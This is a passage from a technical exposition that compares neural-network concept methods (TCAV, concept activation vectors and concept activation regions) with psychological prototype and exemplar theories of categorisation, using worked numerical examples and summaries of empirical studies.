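The gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. For example, if a layer has two units, v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), then S = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.8 × −0.2) = 0.14. Because S is positive, a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8, regardless of the size of the individual S values.

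Any two sets of photographs produce some vector, even if both are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The sensitivity describes how the zebra score would change if the activations changed. It does not classify a given photograph as striped or not, whereas psychological theories of concepts are mostly about sorting. But the same vector can also be used to sort things. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes.

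### Two averages and a flat boundary

Let m₊ be the average activation of the striped photographs and m₋ the average of the others. A nearest-prototype rule calls a new photograph striped if its activations h are closer to m₊ than to m₋. Expanding the squared distances gives

‖h − m₋‖² − ‖h − m₊‖² = 2(m₊ − m₋) · h + ‖m₋‖² − ‖m₊‖²

The term ‖h‖² occurs in both squared distances and cancels. This leaves a score along the direction m₊ − m₋ plus a constant, which is positive exactly when h is closer to m₊ than to m₋. The score is zero on the flat boundary that bisects the line between the two averages at right angles. A difference of means with its threshold at the midpoint is therefore a nearest-prototype classifier. The theorem covers only how items are sorted, and it holds only with that threshold.

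Family resemblance has a similar form. If each vehicle is a list with a one or a zero for each attribute, its family resemblance is the dot product of that list with the attribute counts. The counts are 20 times the category's average, so by this measure typical vehicles score high along the direction of the average. Subtracting m₋ lowers the score of anything that shares features with the negative examples, much as overlap with contrasting categories makes a thing less typical.

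The average of random photographs, though, is roughly the average of everything, so they are not a rival category. Kim and colleagues also describe relative CAVs, for which the analyst trains "striped" against dotted and meshed textures instead. This is closer to comparing chairs with sofas and stools, and it generally gives a different direction for the same striped photographs.

### What a trained classifier's direction summarises

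Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, also derive the difference of means, but by regression. They look for the vector that best predicts the activations from the concept label t, which is 1 for photographs with the concept and 0 for the rest. The least-squares solution is the covariance of the activations with t, divided by the variance of t. If a fraction p of the photographs show the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so the solution is m₊ − m₋, the difference of means. They call this vector a pattern-based CAV.

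An ordinary classifier, which predicts the label from the activations, can give a different vector from the difference of means. Suppose one unit responds to both stripes and brightness, and a second responds to brightness alone. The classifier detects stripes best by subtracting the second unit from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). But adding stripes to a photograph changes only the first unit, so it moves the activations along (1, 0). The difference of means recovers (1, 0) if brightness is unrelated to stripes in the photographs, but if the striped photographs happen to be brighter, it also includes brightness, as a summary of typical properties would.

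Pahde and colleagues tested which vector comes closer to a known concept by adding timestamps to photographs of skin, brightening x-rays of hands and swapping the parts of computer-generated birds. This let them compare activations for the same image with and without the concept. In every layer they tested in one network, the difference of means was closer to the true change in activations than the classifier's direction was, although the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because averaging the true changes also gives a difference of means.

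A second test does not have that problem. Each class of artificial birds had one defining part, so the network had to use that part. In two of three networks, TCAV scores based on the difference of means showed the strongest possible reliance on these parts, while scores based on classifiers were lower. In the third network, all the methods did equally well. Pahde and colleagues still consider the classifier the better choice for deciding whether a photograph shows a concept.

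The classifier most often used for CAVs is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest empty margin. If the two sets are separable, the examples on the edge of the margin determine the result. For example, if the positive examples are (2, 0), (4, 6) and (6, 6) and the negative ones are (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−2, −1), the machine's direction is (1, 0), because (2, 0) and (0, 0) fix the boundary. Removing (2, 0) turns this direction by 45 degrees but turns the difference of means by only about 6 degrees. Moving (6, 6) far upwards would change the positive average but not the machine's direction.

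Practical support vector machines allow some examples inside the margin, and these also influence the vector. Examples well beyond the margin still have no influence, and they probably include many of the most clearly striped photographs. Hampton describes prototypes as representing a concept by its central tendency rather than its boundary, and a support vector machine does the reverse. The difference may be small in practice, because many of the examples can lie on the margin when there are few photographs and thousands of activations. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) also reports that different methods give very similar vectors.

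### How much the direction varies between runs

An analyst who draws new random photographs gets a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples give about a tenth of the variance. This is easiest to see for the difference of means, where m₊ stays fixed and m₋ is an average of N random draws. Their experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models showed the same trend. On tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable of the methods compared for any given computing time.

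The TCAV score often does not stabilize in the same way. It counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and some zebra photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the direction can reverse its sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a single large random set for a stable direction, but averaging over several runs with smaller sets for a stable score, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

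Wenkmann and Garreau keep the positive examples fixed in their analysis. For a prototype, the choice of those examples matters at least as much, since m₊ summarises whichever striped things the analyst collected. They cite earlier work in which different photograph collections gave quite different directions for the same concept.

### High scores far from the prototype

A nearest-prototype rule can classify items correctly even if its score doesn't measure how typical they are. Suppose the average of the negative examples is (0, 0) and the average of the positive examples, the prototype, is (2, 0). The direction is then (1, 0), and the midpoint threshold is 1.

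| Activations | Score along the direction | Cosine with the direction | Distance from the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the prototype | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| (2, 8) | 2 | 0.24 | 8 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The point (10, 0) is 8 units from the prototype but scores five times as high. The point (2, 8) is equally far away and scores the same as the prototype. Using the cosine does not solve the problem, because (0.5, 0) then gets a perfect score although it is on the negative side of the boundary. The nearest-prototype rule still classifies (10, 0) as striped, since the negative average is even further away. A rule like Hampton's, which requires enough similarity to the prototype, might well exclude it.

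Family resemblance avoids extreme scores only because a thing either has an attribute or lacks it. Even so, an object with every attribute listed for any vehicle, including wheels, sails and wings, would get the highest score.

*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) makes a broader claim that faces the same difficulty. It interprets every linear layer of a network as comparing its input with learned prototype vectors using dot products. If all inputs have the same length, a higher dot product means that the input is closer to a given prototype vector. If their lengths differ, an input can have a high dot product just because it is long.

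Doumbouya and colleagues have a different objection to dot products, which comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. People say that a son resembles his father, but not that the father resembles his son, whereas a dot product is the same in both directions. They therefore built a layer that weighs shared features against distinctive ones. When they trained only this last layer of an existing network, accuracy on a bird dataset rose from 36.0% to 44.9%, but the gain was only 0.1 points when they trained the whole network. The choice of similarity measure seems to matter much less when the network can adjust its activations to suit it.

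### Ideals and caricatures

A concept vector gives its highest scores to extreme cases, and people sometimes do something similar. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* distinguishes family resemblance from ideals, which are properties that serve a goal. The ideal food to eat on a diet has zero calories, though few foods that dieters eat do. Lawrence Barsalou and others later found that ideals also affect typicality in common categories.

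A caricature is extreme in a different way. *Conceptual interrelatedness and caricatures* (Goldstone, Steyvers and Rogosky, 2003) defines it as a case that departs from a concept's average in the direction away from other concepts. In the example above, (3, 0) would be a caricature. It is 3 units from the negative average and 1 from the positive one, so the difference in squared distances is 9 − 1 = 8, compared with 4 − 0 = 4 for the prototype. A rule that compares distances to the two averages therefore scores the caricature above the prototype, even though both averages are prototypes.

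Goldstone and colleagues predicted that people would categorise caricatures relatively well when a concept is closely tied to others, and would categorise prototypes relatively well when it is learned more independently. Two experiments supported this. *Isolated and Interrelated Concepts* (Goldstone, 1996) reports that people with relatively isolated concepts also rely more on features that don't help tell the categories apart. In *Evidence for Interrelated and Isolated Concepts from Prototype and Caricature Classifications*, people who tried to discriminate between the categories formed more interrelated concepts, and people who formed an image of each category formed more isolated ones. A CAV behaves like an interrelated concept, as we would expect of the product of a discrimination task.

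Work on faces suggests a similar comparison for CAVs trained against random photographs. According to Rhodes's *Coding spatial variations in faces and Simple shapes*, people recognise caricatures at least as well as accurate likenesses, and they do worse with pictures that make a face more average. One explanation is that memory stores how each face differs from an average face. A difference of means has nearly the same form when m₋ is roughly the average of all photographs, and exaggerating the difference raises the score.

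Directions therefore fit these findings better than distance from a single average does. But a direction extends indefinitely, while a food can't have fewer than zero calories, and a face exaggerated far enough would presumably become unrecognisable.

### Network scores and human typicality ratings

In 2015, Brenden Lake and colleagues collected typicality ratings for photographs of everyday objects such as bananas and teapots and compared them with the outputs of image classifiers. The classifiers had been trained only to classify, without any typicality ratings, but their scores for the correct category predicted the ratings well. Simpler image features predicted them much less well. A category score in the last layer of such a network is a weighted sum of activations, so the result supports treating typicality as a score along a direction at least as much as treating it as closeness to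 an average.

The results for language models are weaker. In 2021, Kanishka Misra and colleagues tested whether models assign higher probability to sentences that place typical members in a category, and found only a modest correspondence with people. In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared models with typicality ratings from studies of the 1970s, including Rosch's. The models' internal word representations grouped items into roughly the same categories as people do, but the similarity between an item and its category name matched the typicality ratings poorly. That test assumes that the name lies near the middle of its category. It did in the maps that Rosch and Mervis made from people's similarity judgments, but it may lie elsewhere in a model.

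Even a strong correlation would not show that a network stores prototypes. Hampton points out that concepts with exact definitions, such as burglary, also have some members that are more typical than others. Typicality also doesn't always match membership. People judge a whale to be more typical of fish than its membership would suggest, and a seahorse to be less typical. A single score with a threshold has trouble reproducing this pattern, though it could do well for furniture, where typicality and membership judgments rise together smoothly.

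### Categories that no flat boundary separates

Comparing things with two averages works only for linearly separable categories, which are those that one flat boundary can divide. A label layer's weighted sum has the same limit. If people learn categories by comparing things with averages, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn than otherwise similar categories that are not linearly separable.

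Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel tested this prediction in four experiments in 1981 and found no evidence that linearly separable categories were easier to learn. Like most studies of the question, theirs used only two categories with a handful of members each, so people may have memorised the members. In 2001, Mark Blair and Donald Homa used four categories with up to nine members and found that the linearly separable ones were easier to learn. More people also seemed to follow the linear separability constraint when the categories were larger. Linear separability may therefore make learning easier for people who are forming a summary of a category, without limiting which categories they can learn.

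A concept activation vector (CAV) can separate only categories that are linearly separable. Suppose one category contains large black shapes and small white ones, and the other contains large white shapes and small black ones. If large and black are coded as 1 and small and white as 0, the first category contains (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the second contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both categories average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. No other direction separates the categories either. People can learn this classification, and a method that represents concepts as regions of activation space can capture it.

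## Concept activation regions and the exemplar theory

Psychologists studying learning met the problem of the black and white shapes long before anyone computed a concept vector. In one type of task, the correct response is to go right if the choices are white and left if they are black. White, black, left and right are each rewarded half the time, so none of them predicts the reward alone. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, note that a theory from 1936 treated these components as independent and so could not explain how anyone learns the task. In their model, people store whole cases and compare new ones with them. Concept activation regions (CARs) apply almost the same arithmetic to neural networks.

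### Similarity to remembered cases

Medin and Schaffer's context model compares two items on dimensions such as colour and form. Each dimension has a similarity value of 1 if the items match on it, and between 0 and 1 if they differ. The overall similarity of the items is the product of these values, so a single large difference can bring it close to zero. For example, a mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but we don't classify it as one because it isn't alive.

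The probability that a person puts a new item in category A is the sum of its similarities to the remembered members of A, divided by the sum of its similarities to all remembered items. Medin and Schaffer work through a case with six figures that vary in colour, form, size and position, each coded 1 or 0. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The new figure is 0101. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, its similarities to the members of A are 0.09, 0.027 and 0.3, which add up to 0.417. It differs from each member of B on two dimensions, so those similarities add up to 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. The probability of A is 0.417/0.687, or 61%. The close match with 0001 raises it above 50%. A model that adds up equally weighted features gives 50%, because two of the figure's features are more common in A and two in B.

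Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 to dimensions that vary continuously. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* gives the formulas of his generalized context model for two categories:

d_ij = c Σₖ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|

s_ij = exp(−d_ij)

P(A | i) = Σ_{j in A} s_ij / (Σ_{j in A} s_ij + Σ_{j in B} s_ij)

Here xᵢₖ is the value of item i on dimension k, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and represent how a person divides attention among the dimensions. Some versions also raise the summed similarities to a power, which controls how deterministic the predicted choices are.

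The exponential of a sum is a product, so for features coded 0 or 1 this is equivalent to the context model, with exp(−c·wₖ) as the value of a mismatch on dimension k. With four equally weighted dimensions and c = 4.8, each mismatch has the value exp(−1.2), or 0.30. If the person then attends equally to only two of the dimensions, a mismatch on either of those has the value 0.09, and a mismatch on the other two has no effect. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that similarity therefore depends on context, and they use such shifts of attention to explain results that other psychologists had taken as evidence for rules or prototypes.

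### Concept density

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, start with the same material as TCAV, photographs that show a concept and photographs that don't, here in equal numbers. They assume only that the activations for the two sets form different clusters, so that nearby activations mostly come from the same set. They don't assume that a flat boundary separates the sets. A network trained to classify animals must arrange its activations so that its last layer can separate tigers from lions. But its training labels don't record which animals have stripes, so there is no reason to expect the activations for all the striped animals to lie on one side of a flat boundary.

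They measure closeness with a kernel κ, a function that gives the similarity of two points. If p₁ to p_N are the activations of the striped photographs and q₁ to q_N those of the plain ones, the concept density at a point h is the difference between two average similarities:

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, pₙ) − (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, qₙ)

The simplest CAR consists of all points where this density is positive. If S₊ and S₋ are the two sums, the density is (S₊ − S₋)/N. An exemplar model that measures similarity with κ gives "striped" the probability S₊/(S₊ + S₋). The density is positive exactly when S₊ is larger than S₋, which is also when this probability exceeds one half. The match depends on having equal numbers of striped and plain photographs, because the density uses averages and the exemplar model uses sums. With twice as many plain photographs as striped ones, the density would be positive whenever the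 probability was above one third.

Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the method with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose a layer with two units places the tiger at (1, 0), the zebra at (0, 1), the lion at (0, 0) and the cow at (1, 1). A flat boundary can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can name all four correctly. But the tiger and zebra have the same average position as the lion and cow, so the difference of means is zero, as it was for the black and white shapes. If the similarity of two points is exp(−distance²), the tiger has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.14 to the zebra, and 0.37 to both the lion and the cow. Its density is (1 + 0.14)/2 − (0.37 + 0.37)/2, or about 0.20.

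| Activations | Average similarity to striped animals | Average similarity to plain animals | Density | Exemplar probability of "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (1, 0) or zebra (0, 1) | 0.57 | 0.37 | +0.20 | 61% |
| Lion (0, 0) or cow (1, 1) | 0.37 | 0.57 | −0.20 | 39% |
| Midpoint (0.5, 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 50% |
| Distant point (3, 0) | 0.009 | 0.003 | +0.006 | 73% |

The distant point shows that the two measures can grade cases differently even though they agree on where the boundary lies. Its concept density is close to zero because it is far from every stored animal. The exemplar model's output depends only on the ratio of the similarities, so it gives this point a higher probability of being striped than it gives the tiger. Unlike concept density, a score along a concept vector also keeps rising far from the examples.

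### Missing attention and discarded examples

CAR has no counterpart to the attention weights. Suppose a third unit responds to the brightness of the photograph, and its value is 0 for the stored tiger and cow and 2 for the stored zebra and lion. A new, bright photograph of a tiger has the activations (1, 0, 2). With the same kernel, its density is −0.11, mainly because the photograph is close to the bright lion. An exemplar model could give brightness a weight of zero, which would bring the density back to +0.20.

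Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that if the kernel depends only on distance, the explanations stay the same when activation space is rotated or otherwise changed without altering any distances, and they count this as a strength. Adding the missing attention weights would remove this property, because the weights apply to single dimensions and rotation mixes the dimensions. The width of the kernel plays roughly the same role as c, and an analyst can tune it for each concept, though doing so brought no improvement for the bird attributes. Training the network may also have enlarged the differences that matter for naming animals, but those differences are the same for every concept, whereas a person can attend to the coat when judging stripes and to the feet when judging hooves.

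The second departure from the theory is made to save computation. Calculating the density requires comparing h with every stored photograph, so for large sets Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector machine with the same kernel. Its score is Σₙ aₙyₙκ(h, hₙ) + b, where hₙ is the nth stored photograph, yₙ is +1 if it is striped and −1 if it is plain, and b is a constant. As in the linear case, photographs well beyond the margin have no influence, because their weights aₙ are zero. Medin and Schaffer allow that people's memories of examples may be incomplete, but they don't suggest that people keep mainly the borderline cases. The support vector machine's region can also differ from the one where the density is positive, so only the density version matches exemplar theory exactly.

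The choice of kernel matters even more. If κ(h, h′) is the dot product h · h′, the average similarity to the striped photographs is m₊ · h, and the density becomes (m₊ − m₋) · h, the score along the difference of means. This score depends on the photographs only through their averages. Storing examples therefore makes CAR an exemplar method only if similarity decreases with distance.

### Tests on digits, heartbeats and birds

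Crabbé and van der Schaar compared CAR with linear concept vectors on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and the birds in CUB. The concepts included loops and curves for the digits, kinds of abnormal beat for the heartbeats, and the 112 attributes from the bottleneck models for the birds. For each concept they fitted a support vector machine to 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested it on 100 new ones. CAR was substantially more accurate than the linear method, especially in the later layers. Those layers have fewer units, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate a few hundred examples. For the digits, using more than 200 examples in each set did not improve the results further.

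The labels allow another explanation of this accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts with a clear link to the classes, and they labelled the birds using the procedure of Koh and colleagues, which gives every bird of a species the same attributes. A late layer of a good classifier tends to group each species into a cluster. A flexible region can then enclose the clusters of all the species labelled "striped", whether or not the network detects stripes. It could presumably enclose an arbitrary group of species nearly as well, for example those whose names have an even number of letters. Testing arbitrary groups would show how much of the accuracy depends on the concept.

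CAR also has a class-level score, TCAR, which is the fraction of a class's examples that fall inside the region. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs fall inside it, the score is 0.9. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the proportion of each class that human annotators had marked as showing the concept.

| Data | Correlation of TCAR with the true proportion | Correlation of TCAV with the true proportion |
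|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR by design. A region that contained exactly the right photographs would reproduce the true proportions, even if the network never used the concept. TCAV measures how the class score responds to a small change in the activations, and this response need not match how often the concept occurs. The correlations therefore support CAR as a way to detect concepts, but they don't show that it explains the network's decisions better.

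In one application, however, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a flat boundary. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of the disease, then looked in the network for the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely a tumour is to spread. Support vector machines with a linear kernel detected the grades with 90% to 100% accuracy. The network's input already included the two scores from which doctors calculate the grade, and detecting the grades required no stored exemplars.

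### Example sets and rules for new cases

TCAV and CAR can start from the same 200 striped photographs, so using a set of examples doesn't by itself make either of them an exemplar method. Exemplar theory also needs a rule for comparing new cases with stored examples.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of data points. They apply this definition to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations using a larger number of units, only a few of which are active for any one input. One can then compare the set of inputs that activate a unit with the set of instances of a person's concept. They distinguish three levels of agreement between these sets. Detection requires a unit or combination of units to be active for every instance of the concept. Separation also requires it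 to be inactive for everything else in the data. Approximation applies the same test to the whole activation space, including regions with no data, and allows a stated amount of error.

The four animals show why separation and approximation differ. Suppose one unit is active when an animal's two activations add up to more than 0.5, and another when they add up to less than 1.5. The tiger and the zebra both total 1, the lion totals 0 and the cow totals 2, so only the striped animals activate both units. Concept density sorts the four animals in the same way. But a new animal at (2, 0) totals 2, so it doesn't activate the second unit, yet its density is +0.11, which classifies it as striped. Knowing that the striped animals are {tiger, zebra} therefore isn't enough to choose between the two rules.

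A person or a network needs some way to tell which things are striped, even if the concept is defined as the set of all striped things, including those nobody has photographed. That definition covers every case, but nobody can store or list the whole set.

Zhang and colleagues compared the set of tokens (words or parts of words) that activated a unit with the set that began with a given letter, using 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that was active for at least 70% of the letter's tokens. The two sets nearly matched in only 5% of cases. The unit for "b", for example, was also active for "getBean" and "listBox". One rule for describing this unit scored 0.93 out of 1 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a high score on new examples did not mean that the rule described the full set.

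### Explanations that show similar training examples

Some methods explain a prediction by showing the training examples most similar to the new case, instead of naming a concept. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) review these methods in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* and motivate them by the way people learn and reason from examples. Usually, the analyst chooses a number k and retrieves the k nearest examples. Distance between raw images reflects the data more than the network, so Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed measuring distance between activations in the last hidden layer. Other researchers weight the input features by their importance to the trained network, which is closer to the attention weights of exemplar theory.

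These explanations show exemplars to the user, but the network usually produces its output by applying its weights, without retrieving any examples. The explanations also use only the closest matches, whereas the generalized context model adds up the similarities to all stored examples. In that model, fifty moderately similar members of one category might outweigh three very close matches from another, and a user who sees only those three would not know this.

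People may also misread the similarity. In an example from Poché and colleagues, a user sees two red, round things and assumes that the colour matters, although the model relies on the shape. The network may even give the nearest example a different label. User studies have generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, but a convincing explanation can still mislead people about what the network did.

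### Murphy's objection and the study of rocks

The psychologist Gregory Murphy accepts that people use remembered examples in some judgments and in learning experiments. But in *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?* (2016), he argues that there is no exemplar theory of human concepts in a broad sense, because many important findings have no proposed exemplar explanation. Metapsychology's review of his earlier book, *The Big Book of Concepts*, lists three such areas: why people favour a middle level of generality, how they extend a fact about one thing to others, and how infants learn concepts. It also reports his complaint that the experiments typically use artificial categories that are hard to learn and have few members and a weak structure, whereas everyday categories have many members and a rich structure. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Concepts*, exemplar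 effects are prominent when people learn new, artificial categories.

Studies of rocks answer the complaint about artificial categories. In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020) taught 67 people to sort photographs of igneous rocks into ten types, such as granite and obsidian, with nine training examples of each. They tested everyone immediately and retested the 58 who returned a week later. The tests included the training photographs, copies of them that had been rotated, cropped and made slightly lighter or darker, and photographs of new rocks. All were about equally far from the average rock of their type, so a pure prototype model predicts similar accuracy for all three kinds of photograph. In both tests, people did best on the training photographs, less well on the edited copies and worst on the new rocks.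 An exemplar model also fitted the detailed answers much better than a prototype model did, although it underestimated accuracy on the new rocks.

Some natural categories may have no useful average. In *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues mapped the similarities among igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks and found that these three broad classes were disorganised and dispersed. CAR is meant for concepts whose examples are scattered in much the same way.

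Exemplar models have also been used for more than classification. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* uses summed similarity to model whether people recognise an item and how typical they find it. This answers part of Murphy's objection, but it doesn't explain how infants learn concepts or how people extend a new fact from one bird to others.

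The evidence from rocks is also limited. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, point out that the model's dimensions come largely from people's own judgments of how similar the rocks are. The model therefore doesn't explain how people make those judgments, and it couldn't sort cats until someone collected similarity judgments for cats. They also cite a large study of natural photographs in which exemplar models lost the advantage they have with artificial categories. CAR takes its distances from the network's activations, so it doesn't need people to judge similarity, but it doesn't explain why the network places one photograph close to another.

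## Telling a prototype from a set of stored examples

Exemplar models have an advantage over prototype models with artificial categories, but it largely disappears with photographs of ordinary things. This is partly because the two kinds of model are mathematically similar. Both sort a new item by its similarity to reference points in a space, and they differ mainly in how many reference points each category has, so either can mimic the other in many experiments.

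### From one reference point to many

Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, put both theories on one scale. Let x be a new item and let z₁ to z_K be the reference points of category A. The similarity of x to the category is

S_A(x) = Σₖ exp(−d(x, zₖ)²)

where d is distance. The probability of answering A is S_A(x) divided by the sum of the similarities to all the categories. If K = 1 and the reference point is the category's average, this is a prototype model, and similarity falls away from the average in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. If every remembered member has its own reference point, it is an exemplar model, with one such curve, or kernel, per member. Models with a number in between are called mixtures.

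Suppose category A has members at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line, and category B has members at 4, 5 and 6. Both averages are 5, so a model with one reference point per category, placed at the average, can't tell the categories apart. Two reference points for A, at 0.5 and 9.5, are enough to separate them without storing all four members.

In *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) argue that prototype and exemplar theories differ technically only in how many points they use to represent a category. Their own review suggests that the choice of points also matters, because two sets of the same size can represent a category quite differently. A method from 1968 goes through the training items and keeps each one that the items already kept would misclassify, so it tends to retain exceptions and borderline cases. A method from 1972 deletes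 any item that its nearest neighbours would misclassify, so it tends to retain items deep inside their category.

The spread around a reference point also affects classification. Watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the two average sizes is more likely to be a watermelon. A prototype model that stores only averages treats this as a tie. If the model also divides each distance by the category's spread, it classifies the sphere as a watermelon and still needs only one reference point per category.

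### Half a million judgments of photographs

For *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people. Each person sorted 200 small, blurry photographs into ten categories, such as bird, cat, ship and truck. About 50 people judged each of the 10,000 photographs. Nearly everyone agreed on many of them, but others divided people between, say, deer and horse. The models had to predict the proportion of people who chose each category.

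Battleday and colleagues tried five sets of features for placing the photographs in a space: raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, features from a network trained without category labels, and features from two networks trained to classify. The choice of features affected the predictions much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both kinds of model predicted people's responses well with the features from the two classifiers and poorly with the other three sets.

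Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, although they made one comparison per category instead of 1,000. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer about 2 percentage points more often than the exemplar model did. The 2019 version, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, states in its abstract that prototype models outperformed exemplar models, but the published paper states only that they can perform comparably. The successful prototype models had adjustable feature weights that were fitted to people's answers. Comparison with averages without such weights did worse than the classifier's own output probabilities.

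Whether a prototype model can sort the black and white shapes from the previous sections depends on which features describe them. If the only features are size and colour, the two categories have the same average. If we add a third feature that is 1 when the codes for size and colour match and 0 when they differ, the averages become (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and a prototype model sorts all four shapes correctly. So when researchers conclude from an experiment that only an exemplar model can explain how people sort such shapes, their conclusion depends on an assumption about which features people represent.

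A classifier's training favours prototypes in this way, because it arranges the photographs so that flat boundaries can separate the categories. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that prototype and exemplar models also did about equally well on pixels and edges, which had not been arranged for flat boundaries. They suggest that the number of dimensions partly explains the result. In their simulations with complicated categories, when there were few dimensions, as in most laboratory studies, exemplar models began to outperform prototype models as the number of training examples grew. With many dimensions and many examples, the two did equally well.

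### Learning the features and the reference points together

Singh and colleagues trained each network from the start, rather than taking features from a finished classifier, so that the features could adapt to prototypes, exemplars or a mixture. Each network had its own number of reference points per category. They trained the networks on 50,000 labelled photographs, without using human judgments, and then compared the networks' output probabilities with the judgments that Battleday and colleagues used. The mismatch figures are averages over ten runs for one of the two network designs, and a lower figure means that the probabilities were closer to people's choices.

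| Type of network | Reference points per category | Accuracy | Mismatch with human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | None | 92.3% | 0.78 |
| Prototype | 1 | 92.3% | 0.55 |
| Mixture | Best number tried | 92.5% | 0.45 |
| Exemplar | 5,000 | 92.1% | 0.57 |

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, networks with about 10 reference points per category matched people best, and those with about 25 were the most accurate. Part-prototype networks use a similar number, often ten prototype vectors per class. The evidence for a mixture is not strong, though, because Singh and colleagues report the mixture only at its best setting. In their other network design, prototypes and mixtures both scored 0.72 and exemplars scored 0.74. Their exemplar network is also an imperfect test of exemplar theory, because its reference points start at the positions of the training photographs but move during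 training, and may no longer match any photograph by the end.

### A shift during learning

People may also move along the scale as they learn. The psychologists J. D. Smith and J. P. Minda tested this in 1998 with 14 six-letter nonsense words in two categories. Each position in a word could hold one of two letters, written here as 0 and 1. Category A contained its prototype, 000000, five standard words that each shared five letters with the prototype, such as 100000, and one exception, 111101. The exception shared only one letter with its own prototype but five with category B's prototype, 111111. Category B had the same structure.

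Sixteen people sorted all the words 40 times and learned after each answer whether it was right. From the start they were usually right about the prototypes and standard words and wrong about the exceptions. They made no progress on the exceptions for about the first third of the experiment, but from about halfway through, they got them right on average. A prototype model fitted the early answers better and an exemplar model fitted the later ones better, which Smith and Minda interpreted as a change in how people represented the categories.

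MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, reproduce this pattern with a single learning principle. Their program, a version of a system called Cobweb, arranges the words it has seen in a tree. Single words are at the tips, and each higher node stores how often each letter occurs among the words below it. The tips therefore work like exemplars and the higher nodes like prototypes. When a new word arrives, the program chooses the change to the tree that most increases the mutual information between nodes and words:

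I(X; C) = Σ p(x, c) log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))]

Here p(x, c) is the probability that word x falls under node c. The sum is large when we can predict a lot about a word's letters from its node.

The program has a smoothing parameter, α, which acts like imaginary earlier observations of every letter. With α = 2, the program misclassified the exceptions for several segments of the experiment and then learned them, as people did. With α below 0.6, it classified them correctly from the first segment. MacLellan and colleagues chose a value that produced the shift, so their result shows that one mechanism can behave both ways but does not predict when people will change.

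### The exceptions decide the comparison

An exemplar model can produce much of the same pattern without any prototypes. The following table compares the generalized context model with a prototype model that uses the same similarity formula, on Smith and Minda's words. Both models give all six letters equal attention. The table shows each model's probability of answering A, which is correct for both words, at three values of the sensitivity c, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance.

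| Sensitivity c | 000000, prototype model | 000000, exemplar model | 111101, prototype model | 111101, exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 79% | 12% | 39% |
| 5.5 | 99.6% | 87% | 2% | 48% |
| 10.5 | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.1% | 76% |

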